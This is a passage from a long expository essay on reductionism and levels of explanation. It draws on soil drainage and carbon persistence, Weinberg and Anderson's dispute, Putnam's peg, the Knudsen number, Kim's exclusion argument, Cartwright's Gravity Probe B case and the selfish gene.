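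Rain at 20 millimetres an hour brings 20 litres an hour to each square metre of ground. If gravity alone pulls water at 20°C down vertical pores, a pore 1 millimetre wide drains about 0.87 litres an hour, so 23 of them per square metre can carry the rain away. As the pores get narrower, the number needed soon becomes impossibly large.

| Width of each pore | Pores needed per square metre | Share of the ground they would take up |
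|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 23 | 0.002% |
| 0.1 mm | 230,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 mm | 2.3 billion | 18% |
| 0.001 mm | 23 trillion | 1,800% |

Real pores twist, narrow and come to dead ends, so real soil drains more slowly than this. A single narrow stretch can greatly reduce the flow. Suppose a pore is a metre long and 1 millimetre wide, except for one centimetre where it is only 0.1 millimetres wide. That centimetre resists the flow 10,000 times as strongly as an ordinary centimetre, so the whole pore carries about a hundredth of the water it would carry if it were 1 millimetre wide throughout. A thin layer of soil that a tractor has squashed can therefore leave a field under water.

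When a tractor compacts a field, it doesn't change what any grain is made of. Someone who knew the chemistry of every grain, but not how the grains were arranged, couldn't say whether the field would drain. The widths and connections of the pores nearly screen off the chemistry, meaning that once someone knows them, the chemistry adds little to the prediction. It still adds something because some clays swell when wet and close the pores between them. Over a longer period, chemistry also helps determine which aggregates survive, and so which pores stay open. Oades (1984), in *Soil organic matter and structural stability*, therefore treats the stability of pores and of particles as one problem.

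A field can also flood because of its place in the landscape. If it lies at the bottom of a valley and the river has raised the water table to the surface, wide pores won't help because the water has nowhere to go. The farmer can test which cause applies by breaking up the squashed layer in one strip and waiting for the next heavy rain. If the strip drains while the rest stays wet, the pores were at fault. If the whole field floods again, she should look to the landscape for the cause.

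### Why carbon stays in the ground for centuries

Soil contains more than three times as much carbon as the atmosphere. Nearly all organic matter could in principle release energy by reacting with oxygen, and microbes are always short of energy, so it is strange that some organic matter lasts for thousands of years. For most of the last century, soil scientists explained this at the level of molecules. They thought that some molecules, such as the lignin that stiffens wood, resist decay, and that decomposition also built large, dark "humic substances" that microbes could hardly digest. The persistent glue in the 1982 model of aggregates reflects this view.

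Evidence supported the old view. In the first months after leaves fall, their chemical composition broadly predicts how fast they rot. Chemists could also reliably produce humic substances in the laboratory by soaking soil in sodium hydroxide, a method that dates back to 1786, and then adding acid, which made a dark solid settle out.

Lehmann and Kleber (2015), in *The contentious nature of soil organic matter*, argue that this method misled the field. The solution has a pH of 13, while soils range from about 3.5 to 8.5, so it dissolves compounds in a form they would never take in the ground. It also leaves behind 50 to 70 per cent of the organic carbon. Researchers who examined soil directly with newer imaging methods found small, simple molecules from plants and microbes. The huge molecules of earlier studies turned out to be clusters of small ones. Lehmann and Kleber say that none of the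 thousands of publications on humic substances has independently confirmed that these substances exist separately in soil.

Evidence also weakened the other half of the old view, that some plant molecules resist decay. Schmidt, Torn and colleagues (2011), in *Persistence of soil organic matter as an ecosystem property*, drew on 20 long-term field experiments, some lasting 23 years, in which researchers used carbon-13, a heavy form of carbon, to follow particular compounds through the soil. Lignin and plant waxes disappeared faster than the organic matter as a whole. Sugars and proteins, which microbes digest easily, lasted about as long as everything else, in some cases for decades. Even char from fires, which seemed most likely to last because of its molecular structure, lost a quarter of its mass over a century in one field experiment, faster than the rest of the organic matter there.

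If the same sugar can vanish within weeks in one place and last for decades in another, the sugar itself can't explain the difference. Schmidt and colleagues attribute it to the surroundings, and so call persistence "an ecosystem property". Microbes fill less than one per cent of the soil's volume, so much of the organic matter isn't next to a microbe that could decompose it. Lehmann and Kleber explain that a microbe can take in only molecules of up to about 600 daltons, roughly three sugar units in a chain. It has to release enzymes to cut up anything larger outside the cell. Organic matter is protected if it sits inside an aggregate that the enzymes can't enter or sticks to a mineral surface. Decomposition also helps to protect what remains, because the smaller and more oxidised fragments stick to minerals more readily.

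Some scientists proposed breeding plants with more lignin so that more carbon would stay in the soil. If persistence depends mainly on access and minerals, this would intervene at the wrong level, as in Ball's argument about genes and disease. Schmidt and colleagues think carbon from roots is a more promising target, because soil keeps much more of it than of the carbon from fallen leaves.

Soil scientists used to base their explanation on a property of the molecule by itself, and now base it on the molecule's relation to other things, some of them tiny and some as large as the climate. This isn't simply a move up a level. A clay particle is much larger than the small molecules that cling to it, but they aren't parts of it, so it isn't above them by composition. How new the change was is open to dispute. Baveye and Wander (2019), in *The (Bio)Chemistry of Soil Humus and Humic Substances*,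 searched the older literature and concluded that the continuum model, which Lehmann and Kleber offered in place of humic substances, was identical to several earlier ones. In their subtitle, they ask why people still consider it novel "After More Than 80 Years". Lehmann and Kleber themselves date the first doubts about the extraction method to 1888.

In *Enzymatic saccharification of peat polysaccharides is limited by accessibility*, Thomsen, Lett and colleagues (2025) tested the role of access by changing it. They gave peat to a mixture of enzymes that industry uses to turn straw into sugar. The enzymes released almost no glucose from untreated peat. When the team first opened up the peat's structure with water at 160°C, the yield rose to 30 per cent, and at 180°C it rose to 50 per cent. The enzymes then broke down peat cellulose at least as fast as cellulose from other plants, so the cellulose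 wasn't unusually tough. This is strong evidence that access limits these enzymes, though heat can alter a material's chemistry as well as its structure, and peat from waterlogged moss isn't typical soil.

Chemistry hasn't gone away, however. Filimonenko and Kuzyakov (2025), in *Activation Energy of Organic Matter Decomposition in Soil*, collected 1,384 measurements of activation energy, the barrier that molecules must overcome before they react. The rate k of a reaction depends on the barrier Eₐ and the absolute temperature T:

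k = A e^(−Eₐ/RT)

R is the gas constant, and A is a constant for the reaction. The barrier averaged 79 kilojoules per mole when organic matter oxidised on heating, and 67 when microbes turned it into carbon dioxide. If A is the same for both, the microbial reaction is about 140 times faster at 20°C. For the enzymes that cut up large molecules, the barrier was only 33. The formula implies that warming speeds up reactions with high barriers the most. A rise from 20°C to 30°C multiplies the rate by about 2.9 when the barrier is 79 and by about 1.6 when it is 33. Filimonenko and Kuzyakov therefore expect global warming to speed up the decay of stable compounds in particular.

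Lehmann and Kleber had called this way of predicting the effect of warming obsolete, because a compound's decay in soil depends so heavily on its surroundings. The new figures don't settle whether they were right, because Filimonenko and Kuzyakov count binding to minerals as part of a compound's stability. A high barrier therefore doesn't show that the molecule's own structure is responsible.

A field study from July 2026, *Declines in organic matter persistence with increased soil carbon* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), also found several causes at once. The team sampled 40 sites along 1,500 kilometres of the Tibetan Plateau and radiocarbon-dated the soil carbon. Soils with more carbon held younger carbon, and 1,132 measurements from around the world showed the same pattern. Plant growth was the best predictor of the carbon's age, followed by the balance of fungi and bacteria. In the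 team's statistical model, minerals and the chemical make-up of the organic matter also affected the carbon's age. The proportion of clay and silt, which many computer soil models use as a stand-in for mineral protection, had no significant link to it.

Soil carbon can be younger on average even if old carbon isn't decaying faster. If a soil has 10 grams of carbon that is 1,000 years old and plants add 30 grams that is 10 years old, the average age falls to about 258 years, even though all the old carbon is still there. Radiocarbon also records when a plant took the carbon from the air, and some soils inherit very old carbon from the rock beneath them. So Zhao and colleagues have good evidence that a soil can hold a lot of carbon without keeping it for long, but less evidence about why.

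An experiment can separate causes that vary together in the field. Liu, Matus-Acuña and Tiemann (2026), in *Interaction of Soil pH and Mineralogy Controls Soil Organic Matter Persistence*, made artificial soils from three different minerals, each at four levels of acidity, and added microbes. They conclude that the effects of mineral and acidity depend on each other. Their soils incubated for only six weeks, a short time from which to draw conclusions about centuries. The best-supported answer at present is that access, minerals and microbes explain more about whether carbon stays in soil than molecular structure does, and that how much structure matters depends on all three.

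### Why two regions have different soils

In *Factors of Soil Formation* (1941), the soil scientist Hans Jenny explained the differences between soils by five factors: climate, organisms, relief (the shape of the land), parent material (the rock or sediment that the soil formed from) and time. He wrote them as a function:

s = f(cl, o, r, p, t, ...)

Here s is any property of the soil, such as its depth or acidity, and the dots leave room for more factors. Schmidt and colleagues list human activity as a sixth. The equation leaves f unspecified, but soil scientists can use it to decide what to compare. To learn how climate affects soil, they look for places where the climate differs and the other factors are nearly the same.

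The Tibetan sites come close to this design. Rainfall ranges from 54 to 654 millimetres a year, while the average temperature varies by only about six degrees. Soil carbon rose with rainfall, from about 4 grams per kilogram to 40. Plant growth and microbes also changed across the sites, so the comparison doesn't separate the direct effect of rain from the effects of everything else that rain changes.

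A chemist could describe both soils molecule by molecule and explain well how each behaves today. But a list of molecules mostly restates the difference if the question is why the two regions have different soils. The explanation is that one region has been wetter, or flatter, or free of ice for longer. Jenny's list is mostly large-scale, but it includes the minerals of the original rock under parent material.

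### Whether there is a single ladder

In Ball's first step, phenomena form a hierarchy, but the contents of soil can be ordered in several ways that conflict. A grain of coarse sand 1 millimetre wide is a basic ingredient by composition, yet it is wider than any small aggregate. A fungal thread is thinner than the sand grain, but it can run through many aggregates and hold them together. A pore is a gap between solids, and nobody could say whether it ranks above or below the thread that grows through it. Craver's question about what makes one item higher than another has no single answer that covers everything in a spadeful of soil.

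Large and small things in soil also affect each other. The slope of a hill determines where water collects, and so whether oxygen reaches a microbe inside a crumb of soil. Microbes worldwide release carbon dioxide, which warms the climate, and the warming changes what the microbes do.

Averages make this worse. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a soil with ideal moisture on average will have pockets that are too wet and others that are too dry. If half of a field were waterlogged and half parched, its average moisture might be perfect for microbes even though hardly any of them were active. The field-level average doesn't screen off the details below it, much as the average in the payroll example was wrong for every machine in the building.

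William Wimsatt, who defended levels as peaks of regularity, allowed for this sort of disorder. His diagram of the levels of nature has neat branches in some places, but where biology meets psychology they become what he called a thicket, where it is unclear what is above what. Alan Love, a philosopher of biology, argued in 2012 that the hierarchies scientists use are local to their fields and don't add up to a single one. Potochnik goes further in *Antireductionism Has Outgrown Levels*. She agrees that science will keep explaining things in terms of large things, but thinks defenders of such explanations should stop talking about levels. In her view, this talk misrepresents how explanations relate to one another, makes them seem fewer than they are, and hides how the choice between them varies from one research project to another. The farmer's clod fits her complaint about number, since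 ploughing, fungal threads, minerals and the position of the glue all help to explain why it holds, and they don't line up one above another.

Defenders of levels don't have to arrange them all on a single ladder. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, define levels within one mechanism at a time. A part's activity is at a lower level than the whole's activity if the part is inside the whole and its activity contributes to the whole's. Their usual test is to intervene on the part and look for a change in the whole, then do the reverse. If blocking the worm burrows slows a field's drainage, and flooding the field changes the flow through the burrows, then the burrows are components of the field's drainage. The test can miss real components that never change while the mechanism works, such as the walls around an engine's pistons.

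This definition doesn't place a worm burrow higher or lower than a sugar stuck to clay, and it doesn't need to, because they belong to different mechanisms, one that drains water and one that keeps carbon. Povich and Craver compare stars with starfish. Each has parts within parts, but the two sets of levels don't correspond. The definition also removes much of the puzzle about causes that cross levels. A tractor that squashes a pore is far larger than the pore, but the pore isn't part of the tractor, so the cause doesn't cross levels.

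Some philosophers reply that this amounts to abandoning levels, since levels no longer divide the world into layers. Povich and Craver say they have kept only the useful part of the ordinary idea. That part may be enough for Ball's argument, which needs each question to have levels at which someone could look for the answer, though the levels can differ between questions.

But the reply works better for the flooded field and the clod, where the explanation explains a whole by its parts, than for the two regions. The last ice age isn't a component of anything in today's soil, so Jenny's explanation isn't at a higher or lower mechanistic level than the chemist's. Povich and Craver allow for explanations that trace how a thing came about instead of how it works, but they don't rank these by level. Someone who wants to know why two regions have different soils has to choose between a history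 and a mechanism before any question of levels comes up.

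## A gas, a peg and the claim that the smallest parts explain best

When soil scientists explain why carbon stays in the ground, they usually mention nothing smaller than molecules. But molecules consist of atoms, and atoms of electrons, protons and neutrons, so someone could ask why the explanation should stop there. The physicist Steven Weinberg, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on elementary particles, thought that in principle it shouldn't. He said the arrows of explanation point down, towards the laws of fundamental physics.

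### Weinberg's arrows

In a 1995 essay for The New York Review of Books, Weinberg imagines every principle of science as a dot on a chart, with lines joining each dot to the principles that explain it. For example, cold fronts behave as they do because of the properties of air and water vapour. Those properties follow from chemistry, which follows from the physics of electrons and nuclei. The lines all seem to lead back to one source, though they could have formed separate clumps, one for each independent science. Weinberg counts this convergence as something scientists discovered about the world.

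Weinberg defends "grand reductionism", the view that nature is the way it is because of simple universal laws, together with starting conditions and historical accidents. He calls the view that the smallest parts explain best "petty reductionism", and admits that it works only sometimes. Diamond is hard because its carbon atoms fit together neatly, but Einstein explained Newton's law of gravity by the curvature of spacetime, which isn't a part of anything.

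Weinberg (2002) argued in *Can Science Explain Everything?* that physicists explain a principle when they deduce it from a more fundamental one, and that a principle can have an explanation even if nobody has managed to deduce it. For example, he wasn't sure that anyone had a good method of calculating the mass of the proton, but he considered it explained because the theory of the strong nuclear force fixes its value. In 2008 a team of physicists justified his confidence by calculating the mass from that theory to within a few per cent.

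Carroll's example in *Downward Causation* of a box of fluid that is repeatedly halved also helps Weinberg's case. If atomic theory is right wherever fluid theory is right, and also where fluid theory fails, then atomic theory can explain why fluid theory works when it does, but fluid theory can't explain why atomic theory works.

Weinberg's claim is about nature, not about how to do research. He is happy for weather forecasters to think about cold fronts and ignore particles. He insists only that no laws of weather are independent of physics, just as there is no life force in biology.

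### Anderson's reply

In *More Is Different*, the solid-state physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepts that everything obeys the same basic laws, but objects to the inference that someone who knew those laws could start from them and rebuild the universe. He calls this inference the constructionist hypothesis. If it were true, only the people who study the basic laws would be doing fundamental work, and everyone else would be applying their results.

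His first example is ammonia. Chemists describe the molecule as a pyramid, with a slightly negative nitrogen atom at the top and three slightly positive hydrogen atoms at the base. But in quantum mechanics, a state that doesn't change over time must have the same symmetry as the laws that govern it, and these laws are the same for the pyramid and its mirror image. An unchanging ammonia molecule would therefore have to be an equal mixture of the two, with no negative end. In fact, the nitrogen atom tunnels through the triangle of hydrogen atoms and back, turning the pyramid inside out tens of billions of times a second.

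Larger molecules behave differently. Phosphorus trifluoride is also a pyramid, but a much heavier one, and Anderson reports that nobody had seen it turn inside out at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms and can be left-handed or right-handed. Living things make only one of the two forms, and it never flips. The basic laws still don't favour either hand, but the molecule doesn't share this symmetry. Anderson calls this broken symmetry, and thinks it is how new kinds of behaviour appear as systems get larger.

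His best evidence is historical. Some metals lose all their electrical resistance when cold enough. Physicists first explained this in 1957, about 30 years after they had all the basic laws they needed. If knowing the laws were enough, the delay would be hard to understand.

A follower of Weinberg can answer that the explanation was there all along and that physicists were slow to find it. Physicists have also got better at predicting how materials behave from more basic laws. In 2014 a team at Jilin University in China calculated that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur, under enormous pressure, would superconduct at about 200 degrees above absolute zero. The next year experimenters in Germany found that it did so at 203 degrees. So Anderson was too pessimistic when he expected such synthesis to be "all but impossible". But the Jilin team relied on the 1957 theory's concepts of paired electrons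 and vibrating crystals as well as on the basic laws.

Weinberg and Anderson agreed about a great deal. Both thought that ordinary matter obeys the laws of quantum mechanics, that minds and storms emerge from simpler things, and that nobody should study storms particle by particle. In *Facing Up*, a review of Weinberg's book of the same name, Anderson (2002) says he agrees with 99 per cent of Weinberg's opinions. Their best-known quarrel was partly over money. Weinberg urged Congress to pay for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, and Anderson testified against it. Congress cancelled the project in 1993.

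The remaining one per cent is about the shape of the chart. Anderson thinks science is "more web than tree", because some generalisations connect many sciences without depending much on the underlying particles. His examples are irreversibility, broken symmetry and evolution by adaptation. He therefore rejects Weinberg's claim that biology and economics have no free-standing principles.

A principle could be "free-standing" in two senses. It might be impossible to derive from physics even in principle, though Anderson's examples don't show that any principle is like this. Or it might still hold if the physics were different. Natural selection is free-standing in this second sense, since it would work on anything that copies itself with inherited variations that affect how often it is copied. Weinberg can accept this and still say that physics explains why the organisms on Earth can copy themselves.

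### Putnam's peg

Anderson's examples need quantum mechanics, but Hilary Putnam made a related point with a peg and a board. In *Reductionism and the nature of psychology* (1973), he describes a board with a round hole one inch in diameter and a square hole one inch across. He asks why a square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one.

The geometry gives a short answer. If the peg is 15/16 of an inch wide, its diagonal is

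15/16 × √2 ≈ 1.33 inches

which is wider than the round hole. A square peg can go straight through a one-inch round hole only if its sides are less than about 0.71 inches. As long as the peg and the board are both rigid, it doesn't matter whether they are oak or steel.

The other answer is about atoms. A wooden peg of this size contains nearly a trillion trillion of them. In principle, a physicist could calculate their movements for every way of pushing the peg, and find that they never all get through the round hole. Putnam thinks this calculation is either no explanation or a terrible one, because it obscures the peg's shape and rigidity.

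Weinberg himself gives an example of deducing a result without explaining it. In the 1960s physicists used computers to work out which elements formed in the first minutes after the Big Bang. They found that a faster expansion would have produced more helium, although one might expect it to leave less time for making helium. The printouts showed this but not why. The explanation is that helium nuclei contain neutrons, and free neutrons decay. The neutrons couldn't combine into helium until the universe had cooled to about a billion degrees. A faster expansion would have cooled it sooner, so more neutrons would have been left to make helium. That explanation is still nuclear physics, but it leaves out almost everything in the printouts.

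A reductionist can also ask why the peg is rigid. The arrangement of its atoms accounts for that, as Putnam agreed. Anderson uses the rigidity of solids as an example of broken symmetry, because the atoms in a crystal hold fixed positions relative to one another and so move together. But whether the peg will fit is a different question, and once we know the peg's shape and rigidity, the positions of its atoms add nothing to the answer.

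Sober's reply to the argument from multiple realisation applies here too, since an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. The peg example therefore shows at most that the atomic account is a worse answer to this question. To show even that, Putnam's defenders need a standard for how much detail an answer should contain.

### How much detail a cause needs

Robertson and Wilson trace one such standard, proportionality, to the philosopher Stephen Yablo. In a 1992 paper, he described a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. We would naturally say she pecked because the triangle was red, though it was also scarlet.

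Yablo's test compares a cause with more specific and less specific versions of it. A proportional cause has to meet two conditions:

- it is enough for the effect, so that adding detail makes no difference;
- the effect requires it, so that a less specific cause wouldn't have been enough.

"Scarlet" fails the second condition because a crimson triangle would have worked just as well, and "coloured" fails the first because she would have ignored a blue one. "Red" meets both. Likewise, the peg's failure to fit doesn't depend on the exact positions of its atoms, but "it was a solid object" isn't enough to explain it.

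Thomas Nagel applies similar reasoning to a pianist. To explain why she hit the notes she did, we need a description of what came before that would have led to the same notes even if the physical details had been different. He also warns that such a description may not exist. If a father asks why all three of his sons died in a war, there may be no answer except a separate explanation for each death. So we can use proportionality to choose the best available explanation, but it can't guarantee that a higher-level one exists.

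The philosopher James Woodward restated the idea in terms of intervention. In his version, a good description of a cause identifies which changes to it would change the effect, and leaves out differences that wouldn't. People can therefore test proportionality by altering the peg and seeing what happens when they push it at the round hole.

| Change to the peg | Does it go through the round hole? | Does it splinter if someone hammers it? |
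|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes |
| Swap a few atoms deep inside | No | Yes |
| Make it of steel instead of oak | No | No |
| Trim the corners until it is under an inch at its widest | Yes | It needs no hammering |

The peg's material doesn't affect whether it fits, but it does affect whether it splinters. Wood consists largely of cellulose, whose long chains run mostly along the grain. The bonds along each chain are much stronger than the attachments between neighbouring fibres, so a crack can run along the grain without breaking many chains. Someone who asks why the peg splintered rather than dented needs these details, because the width of the hole doesn't explain it.

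Explaining why a glass peg breaks can require detail on an even smaller scale. A glass peg under steady pressure may crack after some hours in damp air but survive in dry air. Water molecules react with the stretched bonds between silicon and oxygen atoms at the tip of a tiny crack, which makes the crack grow. Proportionality therefore doesn't always favour higher levels. Here it favours a molecular explanation, though one that still leaves out nearly all the atoms in the peg.

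The standard has weaknesses. It depends on which alternatives someone has in mind. If the pigeon's trainer owns only scarlet and blue cards, "scarlet" tells us when she will peck just as well as "red" does. That may be tolerable, since contrast questions always depend on the alternatives. A harder problem comes from the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall. Suppose the pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles her. Then "she saw red or someone tickled her" covers more of the changes that matter than "she saw red", yet it seems a worse explanation. To exclude it, defenders of proportionality need a rule about which descriptions are natural, and they run into the same trouble with "or" that divided Fodor and Sober. (Researchers have also tried to measure the best amount of detail, for example with a quantity called effective information.)

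### When air stops being a fluid

With a gas, engineers can calculate whether they need to follow the molecules. They use the Knudsen number, named after the Danish physicist Martin Knudsen:

Kn = λ / L

L is the size of the object in the gas, and λ is the mean free path, the average distance a molecule travels before it hits another. As a molecule of diameter d moves, it hits any other whose centre comes within a distance d of its path. In effect it sweeps out a tube with a cross-section of πd². If each cubic metre contains n molecules, then

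λ = 1 / (√2 πd²n)

where √2 allows for the fact that the other molecules are moving too. In sea-level air, n is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ and d is about 0.37 billionths of a metre, so λ is about 66 billionths of a metre. The air gets thinner with height, and λ grows in proportion. Here are approximate values for a space capsule 4 metres wide, based on a standard model of the atmosphere.

| Altitude | Mean free path | Knudsen number | What engineers can use |
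|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 0.000066 mm | 0.000000017 | Fluid equations |
| 80 km | 4.4 mm | 0.001 | Fluid equations |
| 100 km | 14 cm | 0.04 | Fluid equations, corrected near the surface |
| 120 km | 3.3 m | 0.8 | Simulated molecules |
| 150 km | 33 m | 8 | Simulated molecules |

As a rule of thumb, the fluid equations work if the Knudsen number is below 0.01. Between 0.01 and 0.1, they still work if engineers allow for gas slipping along the capsule's surface. Above 0.1, they become unreliable. NASA treats re-entry as beginning at about 120 kilometres, where a capsule's Knudsen number is well above 0.1.

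The equations fail there because the molecules rarely collide, even though each cubic centimetre at 120 kilometres still holds about 500 billion of them. At sea level a molecule collides so often that its motion soon matches the gas around it, so engineers can describe the gas at each point by its pressure, temperature and velocity. At 120 kilometres a molecule may bounce off the capsule and travel several metres before it meets another. The gas next to the capsule is then a mixture of molecules that have just hit it and molecules that haven't, and two such mixtures with the same temperature and velocity can behave differently. The higher-level description no longer screens off the molecules, so engineers simulate a sample of them, each representing a vast number of real ones.

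The boundary depends on the object as well as the gas. Around 1910 the physicist Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching tiny oil drops rise and fall in air. When he used the ordinary fluid formula for drag, his smallest drops gave too large a charge. At ground level, a drop two thousandths of a millimetre wide has a Knudsen number of about 0.03, close to the capsule's at 100 kilometres, and it falls several per cent faster than the formula predicts, so Millikan had to correct for the difference.

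L can also be hard to choose. A supersonic aircraft pushes a shock wave in front of it, and the pressure jumps across that wave within a few mean free paths. The fluid equations are unreliable inside the shock, even at sea level, although they describe the air on either side very well. Engineers therefore often set L to the distance over which the gas's properties change, rather than the size of the vehicle.

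The lower level can also reveal facts about the higher one. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in *Dethroning the Queen*, recounts how James Clerk Maxwell, treating a gas as a crowd of bouncing spheres, deduced in 1860 that its viscosity doesn't depend on its density. Viscosity arises because molecules carry momentum between layers of gas that move at different speeds. If the density is halved, half as many molecules do the carrying, but each carries its momentum twice as far, and the two changes cancel out. Maxwell thought this "curious result" might refute his theory, since the little data available was against it. His own experiments confirmed it over a wide range of pressures. (The cancellation stops when the mean free path gets as long as the container, because the molecules can't carry momentum further than the walls.)

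Weinberg has a good case that one always has to ask why thermodynamics applies to a given system, and that the answer comes from a deeper theory. The same is true of the fluid equations, since whether they hold depends on the Knudsen number, which comes from facts about molecules. But he also says that thermodynamics is "never the explanation of anything", and the parallel claim about fluids would go too far, because the fluid equations are enough where they hold. If an engineer asks why a wide capsule has more drag at sea level than a narrow one, the flow of air explains it, and the path of each molecule would add nothing. Water flows by the same equations even though its molecules are packed together and attract one another strongly.

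### Kim's exclusion argument

The physicist Paul Davies connects this dispute about explanation with causation in *The push and pull of atoms* (Times Higher Education, 1995). According to reductionism, he says, if the arrows of explanation point down, the arrows of causation point up, and everything that happens is the result of atoms pushing and pulling on each other. A fluid or a decision might then be a convenient summary that doesn't cause anything.

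From the 1980s on, Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into a precise argument. His concern was the mind, so Nagel's pianist, who decides to play a sonata and moves her fingers, is a suitable example.

1. Her decision is not identical to the state of her brain. (Multiple realisation is the usual reason for thinking so.)
2. The state of her brain fixes her decision, so the decision couldn't have been different unless her brain had been different.
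3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of her fingers has one, the state of her brain.
4. No event has two sufficient causes at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination, such as when two gunmen shoot a man through the heart at the same moment.
5. Her decision and her brain state are not like the two gunmen.

It follows that her decision doesn't cause her fingers to move. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise. Kim thought it was best, for much of the mind, to reject the first premise. On his view, a decision has effects only if it reduces to something physical.

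If brain states rule out decisions as causes, then by the same argument molecules might rule out brain states, and so on down. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that if there is no lowest level, then nothing at any level would have causal power. Kim replied that a whole can have powers its parts lack. No atom in Putnam's peg is 15/16 of an inch wide, so no atom can have the effects that the peg's width has. On Kim's account, one property can rule out another as a cause only if both belong to the same thing, as a decision and a brain state do. The properties of single atoms therefore don't rule out those of the peg. But the arrangement of all the peg's atoms is also a property of the peg, so it could still rule out the peg's squareness as a cause.

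Carroll gives a physicist's version of the argument. The equations for atoms and forces form a closed set, with as many equations as unknowns, so adding a separate influence from the mind would generally leave them with no solution. He still thinks decisions are real, because a description in terms of decisions can work by its own rules. He recommends using both vocabularies but keeping them separate, and not asking what effect a feeling has on a proton. But scientists mix vocabularies all the time. Robertson and Wilson's examples include a single atom's decay that sets off a nuclear chain reaction, and a wish to type that moves someone's fingers.

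Woodward and others reject premise 4. They hold that X causes Y if some intervention on X, with other relevant factors fixed, would change Y. If someone persuaded the pianist to play a different sonata, her fingers would move differently, so her decision is a cause. If someone stimulated her brain differently, her fingers might also move differently, so her brain state is a cause too. On this account, the two claims don't exclude each other, because both are about what would change the movement, not about which cause supplied a single push.

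The condition "with other relevant factors fixed" causes a problem because, by premise 2, nobody can change the pianist's decision while keeping her brain state the same. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner argued that Woodward's original definition allows no proper intervention on the decision, which would restore Kim's conclusion. Woodward answered that an experimenter shouldn't have to fix the things that make up the cause. Someone who lowers a patient's total cholesterol also has to lower one of its components, such as LDL or HDL, and nobody thinks this ruins the experiment.

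The amendment fits scientific practice, but it assumes that a decision and a brain state aren't rival causes, which Kim disputes. The cholesterol example also shows that a higher-level cause has a definite effect only if it makes little difference how someone brings it about. LDL and HDL are associated with heart disease in opposite ways, so the effect of changing total cholesterol may depend on which component changes. How someone changes the width of a peg makes almost no difference, but whether the same is true of a decision is an open question, and the answer may differ from one decision to another.

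### Whether physics rules its own domain

Kim's third premise is that physics is complete, meaning that physical events need only physical causes. Many of his critics accept this premise, but Cartwright doesn't. In *Dethroning the Queen* she argues that physics doesn't determine everything that happens, even in experiments that physicists design.

Cartwright begins with how philosophers have weakened the claim that everything is really physics. At first they looked for bridge laws of the sort Fodor doubted, such as the one that identifies the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. These laws proved hard to find, so philosophers fell back on the weaker view, which Fodor accepted, that each individual event is a physical event. Later, they said that the physical facts fix all the others, or are responsible for them. Cartwright finds few detailed arguments for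 any of these views, and says their defenders tend to generalise from a handful of successes.

Cartwright doubts that even chemistry, the standard example of a successful reduction, has been reduced to physics. Physicists can solve the basic equation of quantum mechanics exactly for atoms and ions with a single electron, such as hydrogen. For most molecules, they begin by treating the nuclei as fixed in place, though quantum mechanics doesn't allow a particle to have both a definite position and a definite momentum. Drawing on the philosophers of chemistry Robin Hendry and Hasok Chang, Cartwright concludes that the calculation depends on assumptions from classical chemistry and so can't reduce chemistry to physics.

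That seems too strong for the simplest molecules. The approximation works because even the lightest nucleus is over 1,800 times as heavy as an electron and moves far more slowly. Physicists have also calculated the properties of the hydrogen molecule without the approximation, and their results agree closely with measurements. For larger molecules, though, chemists usually have to supply a shape first. This supports Anderson, who challenged his readers to predict ammonia's flipping without first using the pyramid.

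Her main example is Gravity Probe B, a satellite that carried four gyroscopes into orbit in 2004 to test Einstein's theory of gravity. The theory predicted that the Earth's effect on spacetime would tilt their axes by 6.6 arcseconds in a year, which is less than two thousandths of a degree, and by a much smaller angle in another direction. Each rotor was a quartz ball the size of a ping-pong ball, so smooth that if it were as large as the Earth, its highest mountain would be eight feet tall. A spot painted on a rotor to track its spin would have unbalanced it, so the team made the rotors superconducting and measured the magnetic field that each produced along its axis.

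Cartwright spent a couple of years observing the project. She recalls that the design volumes filled about forty feet of shelf, and says that only a small portion of the knowledge in them came from physics proper. The rest included engineering, and the project also needed economics and management. She concludes that physics predicts real events only as part of a "motley assembly" of sciences.

One can object that the engineers and managers were needed to build the satellite, but that only physics moved the gyroscopes once it was in orbit. Cartwright accepts this for a system built to exclude every other influence, but says such systems are very rare. For everything else, she describes two attitudes, one of assuming that any cause we can't yet model in physics must be physical anyway, and one of waiting to see whether it is.

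Gravity Probe B provides some evidence for choosing between the two attitudes. After launch, the gyroscopes drifted in ways the team hadn't expected. The cause turned out to be uneven patches of electric charge on the rotors and their housings. The team spent years modelling the patches, and in 2011 it reported that both of Einstein's effects agreed with the theory, the larger to within about 0.3 per cent and the smaller to within about 19 per cent. The unknown influence was physical, as someone with the first attitude would expect. But the team had worked for decades to keep out every other kind of influence, so the case is little evidence about events in places where nobody has done that.

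## Genes, cells and the five fingers of a hand

Levels are easier to find in biology than in a gas, but harder to separate than in a computer. Ball's *How Life Works* goes through them in turn. Cells read genes three letters at a time to build proteins. Proteins fold, and their shape and charge affect which other molecules they bind to. Cells respond to signals from their neighbours, and two cells with the same genes can respond differently to the same signal because of their histories. Tissues follow rules too. If a biologist mixes two kinds of embryonic cell, the kind that sticks together more strongly usually ends up in the middle, whichever proteins make the cells sticky.

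Ball traces the book to a stay at Harvard Medical School in 2019. He left convinced that the public hears far too simple a story about genes, in which the genome is a blueprint and each gene is an instruction for building part of the body. He accepts that genes are essential, but objects when people use an idea from one part of biology to answer questions from another.

### What the selfish gene explains

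The idea comes from evolutionary biology, and its best-known statement is *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by Richard Dawkins. Dawkins argued that natural selection acts on genes rather than on individual animals. A particular version of a gene, called an allele, can last for thousands of generations as cells copy it, while an animal dies and passes only half of its genes, in a new combination, to each of its offspring. An allele becomes common if its effects, averaged over all the bodies that carry it, lead to more copies of it.

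Selection among genes explains facts that make little sense at the level of the animal. One of Dawkins's examples is a stretch of mouse DNA called t. A male with one copy should pass it to half of his offspring, but he often passes it to more than 90 per cent of them, because it disables the sperm that lack it. Mice with two copies often die before birth, and the males that survive are sterile. The persistence of t therefore can't be explained by any benefit to mice.

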